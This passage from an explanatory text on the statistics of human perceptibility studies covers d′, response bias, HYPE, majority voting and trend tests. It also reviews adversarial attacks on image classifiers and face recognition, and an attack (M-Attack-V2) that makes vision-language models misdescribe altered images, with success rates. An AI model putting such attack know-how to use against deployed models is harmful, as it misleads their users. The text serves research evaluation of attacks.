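A is 1 if the digit comes from one attack and 0 if it comes from the other. The quantity of interest is β₁, the logarithm of the odds ratio between the attacks. The term u varies by judge and is higher for people who miss many forgeries. The term v varies by image and is higher for forgeries that many people miss. The model treats the judges and images as samples from larger populations and estimates from the data how much each varies, so it doesn't need the guesses about correlation that the design effect requires when the individual answers are missing.

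With both terms, a single analysis can support conclusions about new judges and new images. *Intuitive Logic Revisited* notes that researchers used to need two analyses, one for participants and one for items. The model can also let the effect of A differ from judge to judge, which is called a random slope. If some judges noticed the flaws of one attack and others noticed the flaws of the other, leaving out the random slope could make the interval for β₁ too narrow.

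*Creating a digital poet* (2026) uses such a model. Participants judged whether poems were by a human or an AI model, and the researchers fitted a logistic regression with one term for the participant and one for the poem. From this they estimated that people would label an AI poem "human" 52 per cent of the time and a human poem 54 per cent of the time, an odds ratio of 1.08 (95 per cent interval 0.69 to 1.71). The difference is not significant, but if the rate for AI poems is 52 per cent, the interval allows a rate for human poems anywhere from about 43 to 65 per cent.

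With 1,000 independent trials for each of the two digit attacks, the odds ratio of 1.13 has an interval from 0.92 to 1.40. Fitting the full model to the two studies' combined answers would not improve on this, even if both teams released their data, because each attack was tested in a different study. β₁ would combine the difference between the attacks with every difference in workers, pay and instructions, and no regression could separate them.

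## Real or generated, one image at a time: StyleGAN attacks, HYPE and recent photographs

In the tests of altered photographs and generated digits, judges saw each forgery alongside at least one real image. Researchers can also show a single image and ask whether it is real or generated. This task is closer to how people see pictures in daily life, but the answers depend on how readily the judges call any image real.

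Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, tested an attack built on StyleGAN, a GAN that can produce large, detailed images. Workers on Mechanical Turk called 74.7 per cent of ordinary StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3 per cent of the adversarial images from one version of the attack and 70.8 per cent from the other. The attack therefore made the images look only slightly less real. The paper doesn't report how often workers called real photographs real, so these figures don't show whether the adversarial images pass for photographs.

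### An attack tested against its own generator

StyleGAN builds an image from two sets of numbers. The style variables, y, control large features, such as the camera angle and the furniture in a picture of a bedroom, as well as the colours. The noise variables control only fine random detail. To make an adversarial image, Poursaeed and colleagues start from a random StyleGAN image, choose a wrong label and adjust one of the two sets in small steps:

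y ← y − ε · sign(∇J).

Here J is the target network's loss for the wrong label, which falls as the network becomes more confident in that label, and ∇J is the slope of J with respect to each number in y. Goodfellow and colleagues applied the same kind of signed step to pixels, but this attack applies it to the generator's inputs and doesn't limit how much the pixels change. Two to ten steps are usually enough when any wrong label will do. Changing the noise variables makes differences that are hard to see, while changing the style variables can recolour a scene or add and remove objects.

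The images showed ten kinds of scene, plus cars and cats. Workers first named what each image showed, and at least two of three workers chose the intended class for 99.7 per cent of the noise-based images and 98.7 per cent of the style-based ones. In the realism test, workers judged 2,400 images of each kind. The table compares the results with those for plain StyleGAN images, using the two-proportion test.

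| Generated images | Share called real | Gap from plain StyleGAN (95% interval) | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain StyleGAN | 74.7% | – | – | – |
| Noise-based attack | 74.3% | 0.4 points (−2.1 to 2.9) | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Style-based attack | 70.8% | 3.9 points (1.4 to 6.4) | 3.0 | 0.002 |

Plain StyleGAN images are the right control for measuring how much less real the attack makes images look. Comparing the adversarial images only with real photographs would mix the flaws the attack adds with those already present in StyleGAN's output. Suppose workers called 90 per cent of the real photographs real. The style-based adversarial images would score 19.2 points lower, but plain StyleGAN images would already score 15.3 points lower, so the attack would account for only 3.9 points.

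Song and colleagues had no such control, so although their judges picked out about three-quarters of the generated digits, it is unclear how many of those would have looked fake without the attack. Dunn and colleagues tested their generator before fine-tuning, but they kept only the digits that happened to fool the target network, and that selection affected the comparison. The StyleGAN attack keeps adjusting an image until the network misclassifies it, so it has less need to discard images.

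The control can miss a loss of realism caused by an attack. If a generator's ordinary images were so poor that judges caught nearly all of them, an attack could hardly lower the share judged real any further, and it would appear to have no effect on realism. That is one reason to show real photographs as well.

The style-based attack probably does make images look less real, though only slightly. Poursaeed and colleagues don't report how many workers took part, and a design effect of 2.4 would bring z down to 1.96. They also don't say whether the percentages count majority votes or single answers. If they count single answers, with three per image, there would be 7,200 of each kind and z would be 5.3. For the noise-based attack, the data are consistent with anything from a small gain in realism to a loss of about three points.

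### The missing figure for real photographs

The workers also judged 2,400 real photographs, but the 2019 paper doesn't give the share that they called real. Neither does *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021), which includes the same user study. Without that figure, readers can't check the claim in the 2019 abstract that the adversarial images "look indistinguishable from natural images as verified by human evaluation".

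The problem is response bias, a tendency to give one answer more readily than the other whatever the image looks like. A judge who calls everything real gives every attack an evasion rate of 100 per cent. To separate bias from eyesight, psychologists count two kinds of answer. A hit is a generated image that the judge calls generated, and a false alarm is a real image that the judge calls generated. The hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F give the sensitivity for single images, d′ = z(H) − z(F). They also give the criterion,

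c = −½ · [z(H) + z(F)],

which measures how strong an impression of fakeness the judge needs before answering "generated". At c = 0, the judge misses forgeries as often as they accuse real images. A positive c means that the judge leans towards "real", and a negative c means that they lean towards "generated".

Suppose that attacks A and B, tested in separate studies, both have an evasion rate of 70 per cent. The hit rate is then 0.30 for each. The judges of attack A also called 30 per cent of real photographs generated, so

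d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.30) = 0,

and the forgeries are perfect. The judges of attack B called only 10 per cent of real photographs generated, so

d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.10) = −0.52 + 1.28 = 0.76.

The criterion is 0.52 for attack A's judges and 0.90 for attack B's, so B's judges were more inclined to call an image real. If the standard model holds, attack A would evade detection in 50 per cent of two-image trials and attack B in 30 per cent.

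The StyleGAN study could resemble either case. The next table gives d′ for several possible values of the missing figure.

| Real photographs called real (assumed) | d′, plain StyleGAN | d′, style-based attack |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.01 | 0.13 |
| 85% | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 1.10 |

The images in the first row are nearly indistinguishable from photographs. The style-based images in the last row are as easy to spot as the digits that Song and colleagues made for the Kolter–Wong network. Judges picked out those digits in 78 per cent of pairs.

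The difference between the two columns is about 0.12 in every row, because z(F) cancels when one attack's d′ is subtracted from the other's. The loss of realism caused by the attack can therefore be measured without the missing figure, provided that the same pool of workers judged both kinds of image in a random mixture. For the noise-based attack, the loss is about 0.01.

The workers almost certainly leaned towards answering "real". Without that lean, they would have misjudged real photographs as often as generated images. Having called 74.7 per cent of StyleGAN's images real, they would then have called only 25.3 per cent of real photographs real, which is very unlikely. They leaned this way even though three-quarters of the images in the test were generated.

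Results from AI models show most clearly how far bias can distort an evasion rate. In *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models whether each of 198 portraits was real or AI-generated. Claude Opus 4.8 called only 4 per cent of the generated portraits real, while Llama 4 Maverick called 82 per cent of them real. But Claude also called 68 per cent of the real photographs generated, compared with 1.5 per cent for Llama. The d′ works out at about 1.3 for both, so the two models were about equally good at telling real portraits from generated ones, although the evasion rates alone would make Claude look far better.

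People were far less biased on the same portraits. They recognised 85.7 per cent of the real ones and 84.7 per cent of the generated ones, and c was close to zero in every age group from the twenties to the sixties. The StyleGAN results show that a study of an attack can't assume its judges will be this unbiased.

### HYPE: a standard test with real images built in

In *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation, 2019), Zhou, Gordon and colleagues set out to replace improvised tests of generated images with a standard one. HYPE scores generators rather than attacks, but it addresses several of the problems above. Judges see one image at a time, half of them real and half generated, and a mistake on either kind counts toward the score.

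The timed version measures how long people need to see an image to judge it. It flashes each image, starting at 500 milliseconds, then covers the spot with scrambled patterns to prevent an afterimage. Correct answers shorten the next exposure and mistakes lengthen it, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. The exposure should settle where the judge is right about 75 per cent of the time. If every answer changes the exposure, a mistake must lengthen it three times as much as a correct answer shortens it to reach that level. The paper gives the steps as 10 milliseconds up and 30 down, which seem to be the wrong way round.

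Each judge goes through three blocks of 150 images. The judge's score is the most common exposure time in each block, averaged over the three, and a longer time means the generated images were more convincing. For faces of 64 by 64 pixels, StyleGAN scored 439 milliseconds and ProGAN, an earlier generator, scored 364. Two weaker generators scored around the minimum of 100, so the timed test couldn't separate them.

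In the simpler, untimed version, each judge labels 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score is the share of wrong answers. A generator whose images were indistinguishable from real ones would score 50 per cent. Testing one generator with 30 judges costs about $60, compared with $360 for the timed version. Both versions ranked the six face generators tested in the same order.

The safeguards are stricter than in any of the studies of attacks described so far:

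- Judges must pass a test on 100 other images, with at least 65 per cent correct on the real ones and 65 per cent on the generated ones. This excludes random clickers and also anyone with an extreme bias, since a person who calls everything real fails on the generated half.
- After the test, all the pay comes from a bonus of two cents for each correct answer.
- The instructions say that half the images are generated, so everyone starts with the same expectation.
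- The images come at random from pools of 5,000 real and 5,000 generated ones, so nobody picks them by hand.

The table shows some results from the untimed version. The d′ values are approximate because they are calculated from error rates averaged across all judges.

| Generator and images | Generated images called real | Real images called generated | HYPE score | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, small faces | 62.2% | 39.3% | 50.7% | −0.04 |
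| ProGAN, small faces | 46.2% | 34.4% | 40.3% | 0.50 |
| StyleGAN, large faces | 28.4% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 1.19 |
| StyleGAN, CIFAR-10 | 28.2% | 18.5% | 23.3% | 1.47 |
| WGAN-GP, small faces | 1.7% | 5.9% | 3.8% | 3.68 |

The judges couldn't tell StyleGAN's small faces from real ones. They called 62.2 per cent of the generated faces real, but also 60.7 per cent of the real faces, so the first figure reflects a lean towards "real" for both. The HYPE score of 50.7 is still a fair measure, because a mild lean adds errors on generated faces and removes about as many on real ones.

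StyleGAN's large faces and its CIFAR-10 images are an actual example of equal evasion rates with unequal sensitivity. Judges called about 28 per cent of each real, but they were more likely to mistake genuine faces for generated ones than to make the same error with genuine CIFAR-10 images. The generated faces were therefore harder to tell from genuine images, with a d′ of 1.19 compared with 1.47 for CIFAR-10.

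The same type of generator scored 50.7 per cent on faces 64 pixels wide and 27.6 per cent on faces 1,024 pixels wide. The two tests used different face collections, but many flaws are probably hard to see in small images. The subject also matters, as BigGAN, another generator, scored around 20 per cent on lemons and 2 per cent on baseball players.

Zhou and colleagues bootstrapped their intervals by resampling whole judges instead of single answers, so the intervals allow for differences in skill. For StyleGAN's large faces, the bootstrapped standard error was 2.4 points, whereas 3,000 independent answers would have given 0.8. The design effect is about 8.6, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08 between answers from the same judge, within the range of 0.06 to 0.19 implied by the colourisation study.

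For StyleGAN's small faces, the design effect was only about 2 and the correlation about 0.01, as you would expect if nearly all the judges were guessing.

HYPE also has an example of two scores that differ significantly even though their 95 per cent intervals overlap. In the timed test on large faces, StyleGAN scored 363 milliseconds with a method that avoids unusual faces and 241 without it. The intervals, 300.0 to 424.3 and 184.7 to 302.7, overlap slightly, but the difference is significant (p = 0.02). This can happen because the standard error of a difference is smaller than the sum of the two separate standard errors.

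The HYPE results are also a reason to be cautious about the StyleGAN attack study. HYPE's judges called 28.4 per cent of StyleGAN's large faces real, whereas workers in the attack study called 74.7 per cent of its scenes, cars and cats real. The different pictures could explain some of the gap. But HYPE's judges had passed a test and earned money for each correct answer, and Poursaeed and colleagues mention neither safeguard. An evasion rate of 70 per cent among unscreened workers might be much lower among judges like HYPE's.

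### How well people do on recent generated photographs

Most generated photographs now come from diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps, and from newer systems such as the image generator in ChatGPT. Several studies have measured how well people recognise these pictures as generated when nobody has altered them to fool a classifier. Their results give a rough baseline for attacks built on recent generators.

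The studies' results differ widely. The d′ values in the table are calculated from the separate rates for real and generated images where a study gives them. Otherwise, they are calculated from overall accuracy, assuming people had no bias toward either answer.

| Study | Pictures | Correct answers | d′ (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* | 120 chosen to be difficult | 54% | 0.2 |
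| Roca and colleagues | About 1,050 from several generators | 62% | 0.6 |
| *Generative AI Literacy Training*, before training | 97 of people in varied scenes | 72% | 1.2 |
| *Characterizing Photorealism* | 599 of people, chosen to look realistic | 76% of generated, 74% of real | 1.3 |
| *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* | 210 portraits | 85% | 2.1 |

In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (2025), Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues at Microsoft analysed an online game that showed 15 random pictures, one at a time. Over 12,500 people finished it in one week of August 2024 and gave about 287,000 answers. They recognised 63 per cent of the generated pictures and, by subtraction, about 60 per cent of the real ones.

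A player who always answered "AI" would have scored about 68 per cent, above the overall score of 62 per cent, because 193,779 of the 287,000 pictures shown were generated. Roca and colleagues describe the 62 per cent as slightly better than flipping a coin, but overall accuracy is hard to interpret unless half the images are real. The d′ of about 0.6 doesn't depend on the proportion of real images in this way, and it shows that players had a modest ability to tell real images from generated ones.

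Players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. They failed to spot two kinds of fake more than half the time. The first was faces from GANs, an older technology whose pictures look like amateur snapshots instead of studio portraits. The second was real photographs in which a generator had replaced one object. Attackers who freely edit an existing photograph produce images similar to the second kind, since most of the picture is still real.

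Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on the portraits behind the 85 per cent average fell from 88.5 per cent for people in their twenties to 65.9 per cent for those in their sixties. In the original analysis, *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, accuracy fell more steeply with age among people who used phones. People also recognised more of the portraits by Google's Imagen 3 (88.9 per cent) than of those by ChatGPT (80.4 per cent). An attack study that recruited mostly older people on phones would report a much higher evasion rate than one that recruited students at desktop computers.

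Some AI models are now better than people at telling generated portraits from real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, classified 92.8 per cent of the portraits correctly. Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits it was given, but it also labelled 22.7 per cent of the real ones as generated. Kim and colleagues point out that the models may have been trained on some of these pictures, because the study's website had displayed them since August 2025 and its public data release labels the generated ones.

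Training can help people as well, but an evasion rate may barely reflect the improvement. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested 32 United States government analysts before and after a half-hour lesson on typical flaws of generated pictures. Half the analysts saw one set of pictures before the lesson and the other set after, and the rest saw the sets in the opposite order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not be mistaken for learning.

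Accuracy rose by 9 points (95 per cent interval 2.7 to 15.4). Most of the gain came from real photographs, where accuracy rose by 14.2 points. Since about half the pictures were generated, accuracy on those can have risen by only about 4 points. Reporting only the share of generated pictures called real would have hidden most of the improvement.

According to Kamali and colleagues, an earlier training programme had the opposite effect on real images, lowering accuracy by 5 points while raising it by nearly 20 points on generated faces. Some of that gain may have come from participants becoming more willing to call any image fake, which an evasion rate cannot distinguish from an improved ability to spot generated faces.

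### How the choice of images moves the rate

A study's average accuracy hides large differences between images. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*, the share of correct answers ranged from 32 to 99 per cent across generated images and from 28 to 92 per cent across real photographs. Researchers could therefore get almost any average within a wide range, depending on which images they chose.

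The researchers had generated over 3,000 images and kept 450 that didn't look fake at first glance. They then excluded from their main analysis every image that people judged correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, which removed 68 generated images and 4 real photographs. They report both steps openly, and their aim was to study images that left some doubt. But the 76 per cent accuracy on generated images covers only those that remained. If the 68 excluded images averaged about 94 per cent, including them would raise the figure to about 79 per cent.

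Choosing images by hand had a larger effect, which the researchers measured in a second experiment. They reused the prompts (the written descriptions given to the generator) from 39 of their hand-picked images, made at least 11 new images from each prompt, and showed all 482, unfiltered, to new participants. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise as generated than 84 per cent of the new ones. For images that people had originally recognised 30 to 50 per cent of the time, accuracy on the new versions was on average 31 percentage points higher. For those originally recognised more than 80 per cent of the time, the difference was only 4 points.

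For one prompt, people recognised the hand-picked image as generated 37 per cent of the time. Among 12 new images from the same prompt, the most convincing was recognised 42 per cent of the time, the middle one 59 and the least convincing 83. An attacker who showed only the hand-picked image would report an evasion rate of 63 per cent, and one who showed only the least convincing image would report 17 per cent, though both used the same generator and prompt.

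Selection also explains part of the low score in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*. Participants scored 54 per cent on real photographs and Midjourney images chosen to be difficult. This is good evidence that a determined person can find generated pictures that most people can't recognise, but not of how well people recognise an average one.

The choice of real photographs matters just as much, because it affects the false-alarm rate. In the Microsoft game, the three most misjudged pictures were all real photographs from the United States national archives. Only 12.6 per cent of players recognised the hardest one as real. It showed American troops in Afghanistan, and a fast shutter had frozen a helicopter's rotor blades. Filling a test with such photographs would raise the false-alarm rate and lower d′, so the same forgeries would seem better. HYPE avoids this by drawing its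 real images at random from the generator's training set.

These results can also be used to estimate the correlation ρ between two answers about the same image, which the margin of error for stAdv assumed to be 0.05. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* gives a 95 per cent interval of 74 to 77 per cent for the average for the generated images. With about 380 images, this implies that the rates for individual images have a standard deviation of roughly 15 points, which makes ρ about 0.12, more than twice the assumed value. The correlation may be lower for the output of a single attack, since this collection mixes three generators and many kinds of scene.

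If the spread is 15 points, the choice of images alone gives a 20-image study a margin of about ±6.6 points, however many people judge the images. With 2,400 images, as in the StyleGAN study, that margin shrinks to ±0.6 points.

The images a study should use depend on what the attacker is trying to do. An attacker who needs one picture to get past a guard can generate hundreds and keep the best, so the average evasion rate understates the danger. An attacker who wants to flood a website with thousands of pictures can't inspect each one, so a rate based on hand-picked images would be much too high.

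## Comparing attack strengths and target networks

A stronger change fools the target network more often but is easier for people to notice, as the PGD attack on digits showed. Two studies measured this trade-off by testing judges at several attack strengths. In the face recognition study, panels of workers classified 47 per cent of faces correctly at one attack's weakest setting and 82 per cent at its strongest. In the study of bird photographs, people nearly always missed the weakest changes and spotted the strongest more than 80 per cent of the time.

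Comparing target networks is harder because attackers need stronger attacks to fool a network that resists weak ones. A fair test has to separate the effect of the network from the effects of attack strength, source images and judges.

### Four attacks on face recognition

In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) tested four attacks that people might use to keep their photographs from being matched to their names. The attacks are black-box, meaning the attacker can send pictures to a face recognition network and see its output but can't look inside it. Each attack starts with two photographs of the same person and alters one until the network no longer matches them. The strength ε limits the overall size of the change.

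Workers on Mechanical Turk first saw an unaltered face and one altered at ε = 50, the highest strength in the study. They then labelled ten faces, some altered and some not, as "altered", "not altered" or "cannot tell". Eleven workers completed each survey, and the researchers used the majority answer for each face. The table shows how often that answer was correct, with the attack's success rate against the network in brackets.

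| Strength ε | NES | Bandits | Square | SimBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 47% (76%) | – | – | – |
| 12 | 47% (85%) | 42% (89%) | 71% (86%) | 56% (41%) |
| 14 | 56% (92%) | 49% (95%) | 60% (93%) | 55% (63%) |
| 16 | 64% (96%) | 60% (98%) | 95% (96%) | 55% (80%) |
| 18 | 61% (99%) | 56% (99.8%) | 99% (99%) | 55% (92%) |
| 20 | 60% (99.8%) | 54% (99.8%) | 97% (99.8%) | 59% (98%) |
| 25 | 68% (100%) | – | – | – |
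| 30 | 66% (100%) | – | – | – |
| 50 | 82% (100%) | – | – | – |

Each rate almost certainly rests on its own 100 images, although the paper's description of 100 images per attack could mean 100 across all of an attack's strengths. If the nine NES strengths shared 100 images, each would have about 11, and no number of correct answers out of 11 comes to 47 per cent. Square's 99 per cent requires at least 67 images. With 100 images per rate, the standard error is about 5 points for rates near 50 per cent.

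These figures count altered and unaltered faces together, so they are not detection rates. If half the faces were altered, an accuracy of 60 per cent could mean that the panels were right about 60 per cent of each kind, or about 90 per cent of the unaltered faces and only 30 per cent of the altered ones. The paper reports neither the proportion of faces that were altered nor the accuracy for each kind.

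Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues treat 50 per cent as the result of random guessing, but the "cannot tell" button makes that doubtful. If all the workers picked one of the three answers at random, the right answer would be the most common only about a third of the time. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, includes such a button in a task where people name the object in a badly degraded picture, so that lucky guesses don't count as recognition. But in a test scored by accuracy, workers who press the button when unsure will score lower than workers with equally good eyesight who guess.

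### Testing the whole trend

Accuracy was 47, 47, 56, 64 and 61 per cent at the first five NES strengths. No difference between neighbouring strengths is significant. The rise from 47 to 56 per cent has z = 1.3 (p = 0.20), and the rise from 56 to 64 per cent has z = 1.2. Someone who tested only these differences might conclude that strength had no effect.

A trend test asks a single question of all the data, which is whether accuracy tends to rise with strength. The usual version for percentages, the Cochran–Armitage test, gives each strength a weight equal to its distance from the average strength. With n images at each strength xᵢ and an accuracy of pᵢ,

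z = √n · Σ(xᵢ − x̄)pᵢ / √(p̄(1 − p̄) · Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²).

Here x̄ is 14 and p̄, the average accuracy, is 0.55. The weights are −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4, so the sum in the numerator is 0.90 and the sum of the squared weights is 40. This gives

z = 10 × 0.90/√(0.2475 × 40) = 2.86,

with a p-value of 0.004. The test is more sensitive because it uses all 500 images, and small rises in the same direction add up. Comparing only the weakest and strongest of the five settings would give a z of 1.99, barely significant, because it discards the 300 images in between. With all nine NES strengths, the trend has a z of 5.8.

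The trend is borderline for Bandits (z = 1.96, p = 0.05), and there is no sign of one for SimBA (z = 0.4). Strength may still affect what people see in SimBA's images, because the set of faces changed along with the strength. The researchers showed workers only successful attacks, and SimBA succeeded on just 41 per cent of face pairs at ε = 12. Raising the strength added faces that had resisted weaker attacks.

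Accuracy can fall between two attack strengths even when the overall upward trend is significant. For Square, it fell from 71 to 60 per cent at ε = 14 and then rose to 95, although the average size of the change to the images grew steadily. If the true accuracy at ε = 14 were 83 per cent, midway between its neighbours, chance would hardly ever produce a result as low as 60. Something else probably differed, such as the faces or the workers.

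The tests above treat the 100 images as independent, but the same eleven workers judged all ten faces in a survey. A correlation of 0.05 between a panel's verdicts would give a design effect of 1.45 and lower the z for the first five NES strengths from 2.86 to 2.4. A correlation of about 0.13 would make that trend non-significant.

### What eleven votes do to a percentage

A majority is right more often than its members if each member is right more than half the time and they make their mistakes independently. Suppose that each judge is right 60 per cent of the time and there are only two answers. A panel of three gives the right verdict if all three are right or exactly two are:

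0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

The table shows the same calculation for other panels.

| One judge | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 99% |

Majority voting pushes detection rates further from 50 per cent, whether they start above or below it. If 40 per cent of individual judges notice an alteration, a panel of eleven will notice it only a quarter of the time. Two studies, one with panels of three and the other with panels of eleven, could therefore report detection rates of 65 and 75 per cent for equally visible changes.

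Readers also can't reliably convert a panel's rate back into a rate for single judges. Under the assumptions behind the table, the 82 per cent for NES at ε = 50 corresponds to single judges who are right about 63 per cent of the time. But images differ in difficulty. If everyone judges a fifth of the images correctly and guesses on the rest, single judges are right 60 per cent of the time, and so is a panel of any odd size, because voting can't improve on pure guesses. A rate of 60 per cent for single judges can therefore become 75 per cent for a panel or stay at 60, depending on how the difficulty is spread across the images, and readers would need the individual votes to tell which.

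Majority voting suits establishing which digit an image shows because it reduces the effect of individual mistakes, but a realism test is meant to measure those mistakes. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight*, instead calculated a separate score for each of their 35 participants and compared the attacks using those scores. This preserves differences between participants and avoids treating one person's many answers as independent.

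### Equal strength is not equal success

At ε = 12, SimBA fooled the face network on 41 per cent of pairs, while the other three attacks fooled it on 85 to 89 per cent, so comparing their visibility at that setting would ignore SimBA's much lower success rate. At ε = 20, NES, Bandits and Square all succeeded on 99.8 per cent of pairs, and the panels judged 60, 54 and 97 per cent of faces correctly, respectively. Square is clearly the easiest to spot. The difference between NES and Bandits is unclear (z = 0.9), even when averaged over the five strengths that both attacks share, where the panels were correct on 57.6 per cent of faces for NES and 52.2 per cent for Bandits (z = 1.7).

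Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues attribute Square's poor result partly to its using the full allowance on every face, while the other attacks stop as soon as they succeed. Their figures support this, because Square was no easier to spot than NES when the changes were of similar size. The changes averaged 8.5 for Square at ε = 12 and 9.1 for NES at ε = 50, and the panels were right 71 per cent of the time for Square and 82 per cent for NES.

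The researchers also conclude that no attack reached 100 per cent success while escaping human detection. This is only just true, because Bandits at ε = 20 fooled the network on 499 of 500 pairs, and the 95 per cent interval for the panels' accuracy runs from 44 to 64 per cent. This result gives little support to the idea that an attack can't both succeed and go unnoticed, though it doesn't prove that the changes were invisible.

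*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) shows another way a comparison at equal strength can mislead. It presents M-Attack-V2, which alters a photograph so that AI models describe it as a different picture. Ten participants each saw 40 altered images, ten from each of four attacks, all limited to a change of 16 of the 255 brightness steps. The researchers told participants that exactly half the images were altered and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. Participants picked 84 per cent of the images from AnyAttack, 54 per cent from SSA-CWA, 30 per cent from M-Attack and 32 per cent from M-Attack-V2.

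Everyone had to pick half the images, so these four rates must average 50 per cent, whether the attacks were all almost invisible or all glaring. The rates therefore rank the attacks but don't show how visible any of them is. The attacks also changed the images by different amounts under the same limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, AnyAttack altered pixels by 0.054 on average and M-Attack by 0.031.

### Fifty birds at five strengths

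Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person viewed 50 images of birds one at a time and said whether each had been perturbed. The images were ten photographs in five versions: the original and copies with pixel changes of up to 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. One version of the survey used attacks on ResNet50 and the other attacks on DenseNet121, two common image classifiers.

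Participants spotted more than 80 per cent of the changes at 8/255 and more than half at 4/255, but almost always missed those at 1/255. Redgrave and Czajka plot how often participants flagged clean photographs but don't state the rate in the text, and they don't discuss the two networks separately.

The second omission is a pity, because the survey's 3,300 answers at each strength were enough for a useful comparison. If half came from each version and the correlation between one person's answers was 0.1, the study had about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five or six points between the networks.

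Two features of the design may have raised the detection rates. First, each person saw the same bird five times and could compare the versions from memory, so someone who saw only one version might do worse. Borji's design prevents such comparisons by never showing anyone the same photograph at two attack strengths. Second, 40 of the 50 images were perturbed, so a participant who always answered "perturbed" would have been right 80 per cent of the time.

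The examples shown beforehand also matter. Participants first saw a clean photograph beside one perturbed at 8/255, which showed them what kind of noise to look for. A second pair, with a change of 1/255, showed them that a perturbation could be very hard to see. If participants had seen only the first pair, they might have reserved "perturbed" for images as noisy as the example. Seeing the second pair makes them more likely to suspect images that look clean, which should raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms.

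Workers in the face study saw only a strong example, so they may not have flagged fainter changes at ε = 10 or 12. The accuracy at low strengths would then depend partly on the instructions. Researchers could measure this effect by randomly splitting the judges into two groups and showing each group a different example, but neither study did so.

Detection rates at the same nominal strength vary widely between studies. At 8/255, participants judging bird images spotted over 80 per cent of the changes. In a separate test of M-Attack-V2, participants labelled 25 altered and 25 clean images and detected 27 per cent of the changes at that strength. The figure rose to 42 per cent at 16/255. Volunteers identified 88 per cent of the altered images at 16/255 in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), where the changes are meant to stop image generators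 from imitating a person's face.

Some of the gap at 8/255 may come from how readily the judges said "perturbed", as well as from differences in the pictures and attacks. In the M-Attack-V2 test at that strength, participants wrongly flagged only 7 per cent of the clean images, which, together with their detection rate, gives a d′ of about 0.9. If the bird judges flagged 40 per cent of their clean images, an 80 per cent detection rate would mean a d′ of about 1.1, not much higher than in the M-Attack-V2 test. If they flagged only 7 per cent, it would be about 2.3.

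### Why a harder network can give an attack away

Robustness tests by Redgrave and Czajka show how the target network can affect what people see. An ordinary DenseNet121 classified 77 per cent of clean bird photographs correctly. A standard set of attacks cut that to 0.05 per cent with changes of 1/255. A DenseNet121 trained on adversarial images classified 61 per cent of clean photographs correctly, and its accuracy fell to 51 per cent with changes of 1/255 and 8 per cent with changes of 8/255.

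An attacker can therefore defeat the ordinary network with changes that people almost always miss, but needs changes of the size that people usually spot to do similar damage to the robust network. This conclusion combines the results of two experiments, and people might detect changes at a different rate in images made specifically to fool the robust network.

M-Attack-V2 gives a cleaner example because it makes its images using other, openly available models and sends them to every target. At a given strength, people would therefore see the same images whichever model the attacker was targeting. With changes of up to 4/255, the attack succeeded on 57 per cent of images against Grok 4.7 and 13 per cent against GPT-6 Astra. Its success rate against GPT-6 Astra rose to 44 per cent at 8/255 and 68 per cent at 16/255. Detection rose from 27 per cent at 8/255 to 42 per cent at 16/255, so an attacker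 who wants to fool GPT-6 Astra more than half the time has to accept a greater risk of being noticed.

*Adversarial Alignment* (Linsley, Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports attacks on 283 networks using the same 1,000 photographs. For each network and photograph, the attack searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer. The attacks succeeded on every photograph, so the networks' averages all cover the same set. More accurate networks generally required larger changes (a rank correlation of 0.70). However, nobody judged whether the altered photographs looked genuine, and a larger change is not always more noticeable.

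Attacks on robust networks can also change images in a different way. According to *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), large adversarial changes look like noise when they target an ordinary network, but often look like features of the wrong class when they target a robust one. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this on people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They altered the same animal photographs to fool one ordinary network and three robust ones, with the same limits on the size of the change. Workers saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine animals.

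Changes made against the ordinary network had little effect on people's answers. At the largest size tested, changes made against one of the robust networks led people to choose a different animal about 90 per cent of the time. Such an image may look natural, but if people agree with the network's new label, it is no longer adversarial. The effect doesn't increase steadily with the network's robustness. Images made against the network trained on the largest changes disrupted people's answers less than images made against the network trained at a middle level.

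### Making the comparison fair

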